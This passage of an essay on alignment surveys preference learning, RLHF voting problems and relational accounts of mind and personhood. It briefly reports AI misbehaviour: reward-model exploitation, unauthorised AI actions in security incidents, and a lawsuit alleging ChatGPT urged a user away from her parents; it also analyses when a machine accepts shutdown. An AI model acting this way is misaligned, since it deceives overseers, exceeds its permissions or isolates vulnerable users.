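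*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, had the machine cooperate with the human rather than just watch, and introduced what are now called assistance games. In these games, the human and the machine are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to ask questions and learn from what the human does, and the human has a reason to teach it.

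Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let the human switch it off, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for the human, who knows the plan's value and will stop a bad one, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The reason to wait disappears if the machine is certain what the human wants, and it weakens if the human often judges plans wrongly.

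Demski and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine playing an assistance game with a toddler. The toddler may be too inconsistent to have a goal at all, or may want something that makes no sense. A clever helper could also make the toddler seem to want almost anything by choosing the right questions. Demski and Garrabrant think a very capable machine might face the same difficulty with adults.

The original game also has only one human. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues studied versions with several humans. They pointed out that results from voting theory then apply, so people who want different things from the same machine may do better by misrepresenting what they want.

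### From many raters to one score

The companies that make chatbots mostly learn preferences from ratings. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in the InstructGPT paper of 2022. They hired about 40 contractors to rank answers to the same request. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and then trained the language model to produce answers with higher scores. They also penalized the language model for moving too far from its original version, because a model trained only to raise a flawed score tends to exploit the flaws. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

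The scores come from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%. The formula has no term for who the rater is.

Suppose two communities of equal size use the same system, and 90% of the ratings in the first favour answer A but only 30% in the second. The pooled rate is 60%. The reward model fits this with a gap of 0.405 (the natural logarithm of 60/40) between the two answers' rewards. It would learn the same gap if everyone in both communities were torn between the answers and picked A six times in ten. More data wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the pooled rate would be 60% in both.

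The developers then train the system on this reward. Suppose it starts out giving A and B equally often, and the penalty for departing from this has a weight of 0.1. The best policy multiplies the starting odds of A by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. The trained system therefore gives both communities A about 98% of the time, although 70% of the second community's ratings favoured B.

How often the system gives A depends heavily on the penalty weight. With a weight of 1, it would give A 60% of the time, the same as the pooled rate. With smaller weights, it would give the answer favored by a modest majority nearly every time. If the developers had trained a separate system for the second community with the same weight of 0.1, it would have given A about once in 5,000 answers.

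### What kind of vote this is

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that when raters differ in ways the reward model doesn't record, fitting one score to all of them, as this method does, amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. Each voter ranks the options, and an option gets one point for every option below it on each ballot.

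The Borda count is the same as majority rule when there are two options, but with three it can overrule a majority. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A gets six points, B gets seven and C gets two, so B wins, although three of the five raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would have won. Developers who choose which answers raters compare can therefore affect which one wins, even if no rater changes her mind.

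*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), by Luise Ge and colleagues, shows a more basic failure in reward models that score answers by weighting a fixed list of features. When fitted in the usual ways, these models can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so developers can see where raters disagree. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), learn separate rewards for different groups and train the system to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Sriyash Poddar and colleagues (2024) have the system infer a user's preferences from a few of their choices.

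The table uses the two communities to illustrate what these repairs might achieve. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen rating from each community would favour the system's answer.

| How the system chooses | How often it gives A | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | 98% to both | 89% | 31% |
| Best result for the worse-served community | 50% to both | 50% | 50% |
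| A reward model for each community | Almost always to the first, almost never to the second | 90% | 70% |

Helping the worse-served community raises its figure from 31% to 50%, but the other community loses more than this one gains. Separate models do better for both, but they work only when different people can have different answers. A ward, for example, has to share one rota. Separate models also require someone to decide who belongs to which community.

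In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Rémi Munos and colleagues instead drop the single score and look for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. In the example with five raters, this method picks A, the majority's choice. But it doesn't help the second community, because A wins 60% of the pooled comparisons and the system would give A to everyone.

### What people would want if they knew more

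All of these methods start from what people choose or say now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". He wanted the AI to act where these extrapolated wishes agree, and to let dissent block an action more easily than agreement could prompt one.

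The clause about growing up together sets Yudkowsky's proposal apart from the other methods. He thought it would be a mistake to work out what each person would want after reflecting alone, because people predictably influence one another. His imagined procedure still begins with individual human minds, but it lets them change through contact with one another before comparing their wishes.

This makes the result depend on which imagined contacts between people the extrapolation includes. People who had grown up farther together in small villages might want different things from people who had done so in large cities, and the formula doesn't specify which of them to consult. Yudkowsky also relies on enough of the wishes converging, an expectation close to what some critics call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. Nobody has built such a system, so there is no evidence on whether the wishes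 would converge.

### Why build this way

Designers who know all these objections can still have good reasons to start with one agent and individual preferences. The first is that the mathematics is manageable. With one agent and one reward, researchers can prove when a learner's predictions will converge, or when a machine has reason to accept being switched off. Developers can use simple arithmetic to work out that a 60% majority turns into 98% of the answers, and so find this problem before they release a system, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for "the values of the ward".

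Single systems are also easier to test, because an engineer can run one program on the same tasks before and after a change and see what the change did. This argument applies better to ordinary benchmarks than to the universal measure. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that the measure is hard to turn into a practical test because a computer can only approach its true value, so they estimate it by running agents on a random sample of simple programs. Testing a program by itself may also miss what happens when people start using it, but a group of people and programs is much harder to reset and test again.

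The argument from responsibility is that someone should have to answer when something goes wrong. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes the competent adult as the standard case of an agent in both ethics and law, and the corporation as another standard case in law, since it can sue and be sued in its own name. A patient harmed by a rota program can complain to the hospital that runs it or the company that made it, but not to a pattern of interactions. However, Fourie also says that nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions of AI systems in recent security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to any particular company or developer. Having a single system to investigate makes it easier to ask who is responsible, but doesn't guarantee an answer.

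The strongest argument for preference-based alignment is a moral one, that it treats each person as a source of evidence about what matters, whether or not she belongs to a recognised community or accepts its customs. Pooling ratings can serve people very unequally, as the second community found, but developers can discover this only if they have recorded each person's preferences and community. If they had instead asked each community's leaders for its values, they might have heard that the second community favours B and never learned that 30% of its ratings went the other way.

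## The case that thought depends on other people

In reward modeling, each rating counts as evidence about one rater's mind. Relational critics doubt that a rater's thoughts are hers alone, and they can draw on several arguments from psychology and philosophy. The most modest arguments are about how children learn to think. Others are about what determines the content of a thought. According to the boldest, part of a person's thinking happens outside her head, in notebooks, instruments and colleagues.

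### How children come to think

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934) held that every higher mental function appears twice in a child's development, first between people and then within the child. He counted deliberate attention, deliberate remembering and reasoning with concepts among the higher functions.

Vygotsky uses pointing as his example in essays that appeared in English as *Mind in Society* (1978). A baby reaches for a toy that is too far away. He is trying to get the toy, not to tell anyone anything. His mother sees the movement, takes it to mean that he wants the toy, and hands it to him. After this has happened many times, he comes to understand the meaning she already saw in the movement and begins to direct it at her. The reach then shrinks into a pointing gesture, because he no longer needs to grasp the toy himself.

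Vygotsky gave a similar account of silent thinking, in which adults first direct a small child with words, the child later directs herself out loud, and eventually she does it silently. He reported that children talked to themselves more when he made a task harder, for example by leaving them without a pencil they needed, which suggests that the talk helps them think.

George Herbert Mead described a person's outlook as an inner conversation among other people's attitudes. In lectures published as *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934), he argued that people can see themselves as objects only by taking the position of someone looking at them. Small children do this through play, taking one role at a time, as when a child playing shop sells herself something and then buys it. A baseball player has to do more, because he must keep in mind what everyone else on the field will do and what they all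 expect of him. Mead called this organised set of expectations the "generalized other", and thought that a person has a full self once she can judge her own conduct from its standpoint.

These are claims about origin. Mead thought a self could be completely solitary once formed, because it can keep itself company, but he could not conceive of one arising outside society. An individualist can agree with all of this, as Mill did when he traced people's inner lives to their upbringing. Vygotsky went a little further by holding that private thought keeps a social form, because someone reasoning with herself does what two people do when they argue. But a thought can have the form of a conversation without involving a second person. Experiments with children and apes can test these accounts of development, but not the constitutive claim.

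### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge's argument in *Individualism and the mental* (1979) doesn't depend on how minds develop. He observed that philosophers in Descartes's tradition had studied what goes on inside a person, and behaviourists how a person responds to stimuli, but both had studied one person at a time. Philosophers who followed Hegel in emphasising society had mostly been vague about it. Burge wanted a precise case, and he built it in three steps.

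1. A man has many beliefs about arthritis. He correctly thinks that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
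2. Now suppose that the same man had lived the same life, up to the moment when he tells the doctor about his thigh, in a community that used one word differently. He has the same body, the same pains and the same words running through his head. But in this community, doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatic ailments as well, including the one in his thigh.
3. In this second situation, the man doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He has never learned a word that means arthritis, and it is hard to see how else he could have picked up the idea. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, and this one is true.

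The man is internally the same in both situations, but his beliefs differ. Burge adds that the man could have died as he spoke, so the difference doesn't depend on what the doctor says next. It comes from how other people use a word. His beliefs depend constitutively on that use, as the banknote depends on its bank.

Burge can agree that the man in McKinsey's example, who sleeps through a vote on the meaning of "arthritis", would not wake up with new beliefs, so the example need not count against his view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Burge accepts that someone who moved suddenly between two such environments would not normally start thinking different thoughts at once. Burge's two patients, by contrast, have lived their whole lives in different communities.

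Burge thought the same argument would work for many other kinds of words, including those for colours, social roles and historical styles. It probably doesn't work for all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who believes that something exists. It is hard to imagine that her double lacks this belief just because the people around the double use "exist" a little differently.

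### Words that need experts

Burge's patient relies on doctors to know what arthritis is. Putnam had already described this kind of reliance in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), using himself as an example. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and had the same concept of both, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. Yet he still referred to elms when he said "elm" and to beeches when he said "beech". Since nothing in his head distinguished the two, he concluded that the difference in reference must come from elsewhere, in particular from people who can tell the trees apart.

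Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He compared a community to a factory in which some people have the job of wearing gold rings, others sell them, and a few test whether a ring is really gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but only the testers need to know how to tell whether something is gold. He wrote that a word like "gold" is less like a hammer, which one person can use, than like a steamship, which needs a crew.

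Putnam suggested that every community divides the labour in this way for at least some of its words. "Chair" needs no experts, and neither did "water" before the rise of chemistry. The elm example makes a better case that thoughts depend on other people than Putnam's most famous example, in which the lakes on two planets hold different liquids. That example shows at most that thoughts depend on a person's surroundings. If a castaway had never met anyone, her thoughts could still depend on the liquid in her lake in the same way.

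Putnam was writing about what words mean, and Burge and the British philosopher Colin McGinn extended the point to what people think. For example, a woman who can't recognise an elm can still wonder whether the tree outside her window is one. A forester could answer her question by looking at the tree, so the question isn't only about the vague idea in her head.

### Is the mistake only about a word?

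The main objection to Burge is that his patient has misunderstood the word "arthritis", which he thinks covers ailments of the thigh as well as the joints. On this view, we should describe him as believing that he has this broader ailment, which philosophers call "tharthritis". That belief is true, and his double shares it. Tim Crane supports this reading by pointing out that the two men are disposed to behave in the same ways. Kent Bach argues that the odd conclusions the patient draws about his disease are evidence that he isn't thinking about arthritis.

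Burge answers that people ordinarily take a speaker's words to have their standard meaning, even when they know that the speaker only partly understands them. The patient treats his own words the same way. When the doctor corrects him, he admits that he was wrong instead of replying that he meant something else and was right all along. Burge thinks that by using a public word, the patient took on a responsibility to the conventions that govern it.

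Burge allows exceptions. Suppose someone thinks that "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink and says that he has had orangutan for breakfast all week. Nobody should conclude that he believes he has been drinking apes. But Burge doesn't specify how much a person has to understand to have the concept. *Incorrect understanding and concept possession* (*Philosophical Explorations*, 2004) finds his answer to the objection unconvincing and answers instead that no alternative concept matches the patient's misunderstanding.

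Redescribing the patient's belief also makes disagreement hard to explain. The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined believing that only calcium deposits cause arthritis, while a friend named Arthur knows better. Both say, "Carl has arthritis." Davidson thought it would be misleading to report that they believe the same thing. Wikforss, in *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors*, replies that they then can't disagree about what causes arthritis either, because each is thinking of a different disease. People have countless small disagreements of this kind, so hardly any two people would share a thought. This is a serious problem for individualists who want to explain how a dissenter can disagree with her whole society. If her unusual views about fairness gave her a different concept of fairness, she would be talking about something else instead of disagreeing.

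Wikforss nevertheless sides with the individualist, and suggests that the patient's false belief about arthritis is an ordinary mistake of fact, not a mistake about meaning. The other community may then have the same concept of arthritis but a different medical theory, just as our own doctors might one day discover that the disease also affects the ligaments. If so, the two men have the same belief.

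Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, answers that this objection confuses what the people in the story can know with what is true in it. They may be unable to tell a difference in meaning from a difference in theory, but Burge is entitled to stipulate which one it is. She also cites a later example of Burge's in which nobody misunderstands a word. A man can recognise sofas and knows what everyone says about them, but he comes to suspect that they are really works of art or religious objects, and proposes sensible tests. His double lives where the things that look like sofas really are works of art or religious objects, and would collapse if anyone sat on them. So the man has a false belief about sofas, while his double has a true belief about something else.

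The arthritis example is more open to the objection that the thinker has misunderstood a word. The sofa example avoids that objection, but it changes the furniture as well as the community, so it is weaker evidence than the arthritis example that other people, rather than things, help determine what someone thinks.

Other individualists accept what Burge says about reports of belief but deny that these reports capture what matters to psychology. Suppose Jane correctly learns that the French word "arthrite" names a disease of the joints. She doesn't realise that it means the same as "arthritis", which she thinks can affect the thigh. She applies the French word to her knee and the English word to her thigh. The report "Jane believes that she has arthritis" then seems to describe both beliefs, but they lead her to do different things. If a French doctor offered her a cure for "arthrite", she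 would take it and keep looking for a cure for her thigh. To predict this, a psychologist would need a more detailed description than the ordinary report.

This fits Egan's view that the right description depends on what one is trying to explain. Fodor's kind of psychology can explain how Jane reasons without mentioning her neighbours, but it has to mention them when the question is whether she and her doctor agree, because they can only agree or disagree if they are thinking about the same disease.

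Philosophers remain divided. Dunlup and Gerken write in *Burge, Tyler* that Burge's view has gone from unorthodox to orthodox, but in a 2009 survey only 51% of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism about content, while 20% favoured the opposing view. Both sides also rely on judgements about imaginary cases, and these judgements may vary between cultures. In 2004, Édouard Machery and colleagues found that most of the East Asian participants they surveyed judged a related case about names differently from most Western philosophers.

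### Whether anyone could think alone

Burge's argument concerns particular beliefs. If it is right, someone who grew up alone might have no thoughts about arthritis but could still have plenty of others. Davidson rejected Burge's account of the patient but made the more sweeping claim that a creature can't think at all unless it interacts with a second creature in a world they share.

Suppose a child looks at a table and says "table". Light, nerve signals and the table itself all helped to cause her response. Davidson argued that it counts as a response to the table because another person is responding to both the table and the child, and the table is where the causal chains leading to their two responses meet. He also thought that she needs other people to get the idea that she could be wrong, which is harder to accept. A castaway who bites into a wax pear has good reason to think she made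 a mistake, even if nobody is there to tell her.

In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke drew another argument from Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57, and she now answers 125 when asked for 68 plus 57. Her past answers also fit a different rule, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke's Wittgenstein can find no fact about her, taken alone, that shows she meant addition. He concludes that it makes sense to say she is following one rule rather than the other only if a community can check her answers against its own. But the community has also given only a finite number of answers, so the same doubt seems to apply to it.

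### Thinking with notebooks and crews

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that some thinking takes place partly outside the head. This goes further than the claim that other people help to determine what a thought is about, which could be true even if all thinking took place inside the head. They describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down everything he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and walks there too.

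People would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same about Otto before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They argue that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count outside it. The notebook meets their conditions because Otto always has it with him, can easily find what he needs in it, and trusts it without checking. Most people's use of an encyclopedia wouldn't meet them.

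The doctors in Burge's example could be far away, and they play no part in what the patient does next. Otto, by contrast, uses his notebook to find his way. If someone took it away, he would do worse, just as he would if he lost part of his brain.

Otto's notebook extends his mind without making it depend on other people, but Clark and Chalmers suggest that another person could play the same role. In an unusually interdependent couple, for instance, one partner's beliefs might serve the other as the notebook serves Otto.

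In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied the navigation team of a US Navy ship. Near land, the team worked out the ship's position every few minutes.

1. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks through a telescopic instrument and read off the direction of each.
2. They reported the directions by telephone to another sailor, who told them when to take the readings and wrote the results in a log.
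3. The plotter drew each direction as a line on the chart. The ship was where the lines crossed.

Nobody performed the whole computation. The sailors taking the readings didn't have to know how to plot a position, the plotter didn't have to see the landmarks, and the people who made the chart had done part of the computation before the ship left port.

When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the team had to do several additions by hand to correct each reading. After some confusion, they settled into an efficient way of dividing up the sums. Hutchins found that nobody had planned it and that each sailor had adjusted to what the others were doing.

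Hutchins concluded that a team can have cognitive properties that none of its members has. How well a team of sailors remembers readings and catches errors depends on who talks to whom as well as on each sailor's ability. He also used this conclusion to criticize Fodor's view that the mind works like a computer. Hutchins argued that computers originally imitated a person doing sums with written symbols. Cognitive scientists, he said, then imagined the whole arrangement inside the person's head and overlooked the paper, the hands and the other people.

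### The coupling objection

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that arguments like these rest on a fallacy. They accept that Otto depends on his notebook and that the two constantly affect each other. But they say that being coupled to a thing doesn't make it part of one's mind. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room's temperature changes, and its bending turns the heating on and off, but the bending doesn't extend into the room.

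Adams and Aizawa also point to differences between notebooks and memories. The words in the notebook mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean, whereas genuine thoughts, in their view, have meaning without any such agreement. Human memory also has quirks that a notebook lacks, such as recalling the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle.

Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010), which shares its title with the original article, includes both their objection and a reply by Clark. Clark agrees that a pencil doesn't start thinking when someone picks it up, but a single neuron doesn't think either, even though it is part of a system that does. On his account, the coupling matters because it produces a larger system, and the question is whether that system functions as a mind. As for the quirks of memory, he thinks it is a mistake to require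 every mind to work like a human brain in detail.

Clark's reply shows that critics can't settle the matter by asking whether a notebook thinks. But he still needs an account of what makes a system cognitive, and philosophers don't agree on one. Otto's notebook plausibly counts as part of a cognitive system if storing information and using it to guide action is enough, but not if meaning has to be independent of convention.

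The same uncertainty affects Hutchins's ship, but it matters less there. Adams and Aizawa could accept his whole description of how the readings became a position on the chart and still say that the sailors did the thinking and the team coordinated them. His finding that no one performed the whole computation would be true either way.

### What the arguments would establish

If Vygotsky and Mead are right, a mind like an adult human's could not have developed without other people. This is a causal claim, which Cartesian individualism can accommodate. If Burge is right, two people who are exactly alike inside can have different beliefs because their communities use words differently. That contradicts Cartesian individualism, at least for concepts that people adopt from others. Putnam's argument establishes that what a speaker's word refers to can depend on other speakers, but it applies to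 thought only with the further step that McGinn and Burge took. The arguments of Davidson and Kripke's Wittgenstein would establish the much stronger claim that an individual who had always been alone could not think or follow a rule at all.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, some of a person's beliefs and mental processes include things outside her body, and perhaps other people. But the belief about 53rd Street would still be Otto's. Hutchins's study shows that a group can carry out a computation that no member carries out.

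None of these arguments by itself shows that groups have minds. In Burge's example, the patient has the belief about his thigh, and his community may never have heard of him. The navigation team comes closer because it computes as a group, but a pocket calculator also computes. To show that the team had a mind, someone would have to argue that it believed or wanted things as a unit, or that computing is enough for having a mind.

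These arguments also don't show that a community's values outrank those of its members. Suppose a nurse rates a proposed rota as unfair, and her ward's customs partly determine what she means by "unfair". Developers would then need to know something about the ward to interpret her rating. If they pooled it with ratings from a ward that used the word differently, they might be combining answers to two different questions. But even if they knew what she meant, they would still have to decide whether to follow her judgement or the ward's when the two conflicted.

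## Ubuntu, Confucian and feminist accounts of the person, and their use in AI ethics

Burge's patient depends on other people for what he believes about his illness, but the example doesn't suggest that he depends on them to be a person. African, Confucian and feminist philosophers have claimed that personhood, the self and self-government do depend on other people. Writers on AI ethics have drawn on all three traditions to argue that developers should change how they collect data and judge systems, and what they count as harm.

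### Becoming a person through others

Ubuntu is a family of southern African ethical ideas according to which a person becomes a person through other persons. Its best-known motto comes from the Kenyan philosopher and theologian John Mbiti, who wrote in *African Religions and Philosophy* (1969), "I am because we are, and since we are, therefore I am." *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* also quotes the lines before it, where Mbiti says that whatever happens to the individual happens to the whole group, and vice versa.

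Mbiti claims that an individual owes his existence to other people, including past generations. Mill could have accepted this as a causal claim. Mbiti also claims that the individual "is simply part of the whole", which is a constitutive claim. He was describing how he believed African societies understood people, so he didn't try to derive the second claim from the first.

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti developed the motto into a thesis in *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984). He argued that people acquire personhood by degrees, as a community takes them in. *Rethinking solidarity towards equity in global health* quotes him describing personhood as something "which has to be achieved", for which being born human isn't enough. In his view, a newborn has barely begun to acquire it. Initiation, marriage, parenthood and the duties of age make someone more fully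 a person, though people can fail to become one. Menkiti pointed out that English speakers call a baby "it", and that African communities often mourn an elder with far more ceremony than a small child. On his account, the dead remain persons as long as the living remember them by name, and then become "its" again.

Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher who studied Akan thought, called this view radical communitarianism and defended a moderate version. He agreed that people are social from the start, citing an Akan proverb that a man who descends from heaven descends into a human society. But he argued that people also have reason, a moral sense and the ability to choose, which no community gives them. These abilities let them question their community's values, as reformers do. He concluded that individuals have rights before anybody recognises them, although he also gave great weight to duties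 and thought the community's good could sometimes override a right.

Gyekye could explain much of Menkiti's evidence by separating two uses of the word "person". Akan speakers may say that a cruel man is not a person. They are condemning his conduct, and don't mean that he has stopped being human or that anyone may kill him. Gyekye agreed that people earn personhood in this moral sense, but he saw no reason to think that they gain more of it just by getting older, since some elders are wicked.

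This seems right, and it makes the idea that personhood comes in degrees seem much less strange, because the idea becomes a claim about character. It also weakens the case against individualism, because if Gyekye is correct, whoever earns the title of person already existed, with her reason and her rights, before she earned it.

Thaddeus Metz, an American philosopher who has worked mostly in South Africa, looked for a single principle behind Ubuntu. In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), he proposed that an action is right to the extent that it produces harmony and reduces discord. *Promoting Responsible Use of AI in African Healthcare* explains that harmony, for Metz, combines identity with solidarity. People identify with one another when they think of themselves as "we" and pursue shared ends. They show solidarity when they care how one another's lives go and help for one another's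 sake. Football teammates who dislike each other could still identify with one another without showing solidarity, and an anonymous donor helps people without identifying with them.

A rule that required only more harmony might let a village drive out an awkward neighbour. Metz answers this objection in a later formulation, which Dignum (2022) quotes in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*. On this account, persons have a superlative worth because of their "capacity to relate to others in a communal way", and violating someone's human rights gravely disrespects that capacity. A hermit who never uses the capacity still has it, so she keeps her dignity. Metz therefore bases people's worth on their capacity for communal relationships, but remains close to normative individualism about who matters.

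### The self as the sum of its roles

Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, who translated the *Analects* of Confucius together, defended what they called Confucian role ethics, the view that a person is the sum of the roles she lives, such as daughter, sister, teacher and neighbour. Rosemont insisted that people live these roles and don't just play them as an actor would, because there is no further self underneath. Becoming a parent, or losing one, would then partly change who a person is. The claim that roles constitute a person is stronger than Metz needs.

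The roles come with standards. Being good means being a good daughter to this mother and a good teacher to these students, and children learn this at home before they learn any general principle. Being a good son or daughter doesn't mean always obeying. In the *Classic of Family Reverence*, which Ames and Rosemont also translated, a pupil asks whether a good son simply does what his father orders. Confucius scornfully answers that a father about to do wrong needs a son who will argue with him.

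Other scholars of Confucianism think this reading is incomplete. In a 1994 exchange with Ames, Irene Bloom argued that Mencius, the most influential of Confucius's early followers, believed in a nature that all humans share. Mencius asks his readers to imagine a person who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. Anyone would feel alarm, he says, and not from a wish to please the child's parents or win a good reputation. He adds that people have the beginnings of virtue just as they have four limbs. If Bloom is right, these beginnings don't come from people's roles.

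Ames reads "nature" in Mencius as mostly something people achieve, from slight beginnings, through family and culture. Ames and Bloom therefore disagree about Mencius much as Menkiti and Gyekye disagree about African thought. Bloom's reading has the advantage of easily explaining why the passer-by at the well should care about a child she has no particular tie to.

Qin Zhu and colleagues applied Confucian ethics to robots in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (2020). They argue that a robot that receives an unethical request should rebuke the person who made it, even if that is impolite, because people become better with help from companions who correct them. This design conflicts with some preference-based alignment. If users dislike rebukes and rate them badly, a robot trained with a reward model based on those ratings will learn not to rebuke them. A designer who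 also wanted the rebuke to suit the robot's role, such as a nurse's assistant or a child's tutor, would be moving towards norm-based alignment.

### Governing oneself with other people's help

Autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself. Many feminist philosophers objected to the usual picture of it, an independent man who needs nobody, partly because such a man relied on others to cook his meals and raise his children. Some were ready to give up the ideal, but others kept it because women had good reason to want a word for what they lacked when husbands and fathers made decisions for them. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected work by the second group in *Relational Autonomy* (2000).

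The term "relational autonomy" covers both causal and constitutive claims. Diana Meyers treats autonomy as a set of skills, such as working out what one wants and standing by it, which people learn from others. A girl whose family laughs at every opinion she offers may never learn them. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* defines relational autonomy in this causal way, as the idea that relationships and institutions significantly influence a person's capacity for self-government, and a liberal individualist has no reason to reject that idea.

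Marina Oshana makes the constitutive claim that a person's autonomy consists partly in how much power other people have over her. Even if a woman has thought carefully and is content to let her husband make every decision, Oshana holds that she isn't autonomous, because he could overrule her if she changed her mind. John Christman objects that such accounts deny autonomy to people who have really chosen their way of life. Andrea Westlund takes a position between these, holding that a deferential wife governs herself if she is ready to answer for her choices when others question them. This readiness belongs to the woman herself, but it concerns how she responds to other people.

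Oshana's claim matters for AI because it makes consent weaker evidence of autonomy. If the only lender in a poor district uses an automated system to set its terms, a borrower may read every condition and click "agree" but still have very little control over the result. Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) argue in *Decolonizing AI Ethics* that the principle of autonomy in AI ethics, in its current form, fails to cover many violations of people's autonomy, along with harms tied to the legacy of colonisation. They want to rebuild the principle from feminist and Ubuntu accounts of relational autonomy. Designers who adopted it as their standard would have to examine what choices users have as well as whether they consented.

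*Fatal deception* applies the idea to chatbots, arguing that one that offers connection without effort or compromise can displace friends and family, and with them part of what a person needs to govern herself. It cites a lawsuit on behalf of Hannah Madden, aged 32, which alleges that ChatGPT told her that her parents "played roles in a story too small for your soul". One allegation can't show how often this happens, but developers could measure whether people see more or less of their friends after months of using a companion program. User ratings wouldn't show this, because someone whose friends are drifting away may still rate every conversation highly.

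Moffat (2023) applies relational autonomy to the machines themselves, describing autonomous systems as "interdependent, entangled constellations" instead of isolated individuals. This description fits how companies build and run such systems, but it makes it harder to say who should answer for a harm, which matters for any ethics that holds only single individuals accountable.

### From the person to the data

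In an essay for *Aeon*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane (2017) contrasted Mbiti's sentence with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". She argued that psychologists still design experiments as if minds were self-contained. Memory experiments, for example, often take a person away from her home and family and test her with flashcards, which makes sense if memory is just inside her skull. Birhane prefers the Russian philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin's view that people need to see themselves through others to form a coherent picture of who they are.

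Birhane's most striking evidence concerns prisoners in solitary confinement. After long enough alone, they become confused and anxious and their sense of time is distorted, and Birhane reports that their sense of self dissolves. If so, people need company to keep a self as well as to acquire one, which goes beyond what Mead claimed. But this dependence could still be only causal, like our dependence on sleep, which isn't part of the self. People who go without sleep for long enough also become confused about who and where they are.

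Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, carries the argument into machine learning. She objects to a "rational" outlook, which she traces through Newton and Descartes back to Plato, and on which a detached observer can find timeless patterns in neutral data. She draws her alternative from Ubuntu, Bakhtin, Black feminist thought and a school of cognitive science that studies how people make sense of things together. She says explicitly that she offers no list of solutions. She does ask developers to work differently, though:

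- They should start from the people whom a system is likeliest to harm, because those people are best placed to recognise the harm.
- Before asking how to make a dataset representative, they should ask what the tool is for, who benefits and who gets hurt.
- When they find a pattern, they should find out why it exists before they use it to predict anything.
- They should treat any definition of fairness as open to revision, since societies change their minds about what is fair.

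One of Birhane's examples is a finding that systems for detecting pedestrians make more errors with dark-skinned people. This is a serious fault, but explaining why doesn't require a relational account. An individualist can count the errors, note that each one endangers somebody, and demand better training data. Birhane's questions are more useful where a tool would cause harm even if it made no errors. A landlord who could predict perfectly which tenants will fall behind on the rent could turn them away more effectively, so improving the dataset would make the harm worse.

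St Johns, in *Against Relationality*, accuses Birhane of borrowing from the Western thought she condemns. The idea of "lived experience" came from the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey, and the nationalist writer Ernst Jünger found it just as useful as progressives do. St Johns also points out that nobody would know that Black women have the highest rate of pregnancy complications without the kind of statistics Birhane distrusts. The point about Jünger is good, because an appeal to experience doesn't settle whose experience should count. The other criticisms are less fair, because Birhane names her Western sources, acknowledges that the line between rational and relational thinking is fuzzy, and asks how data could help people understand oppression.

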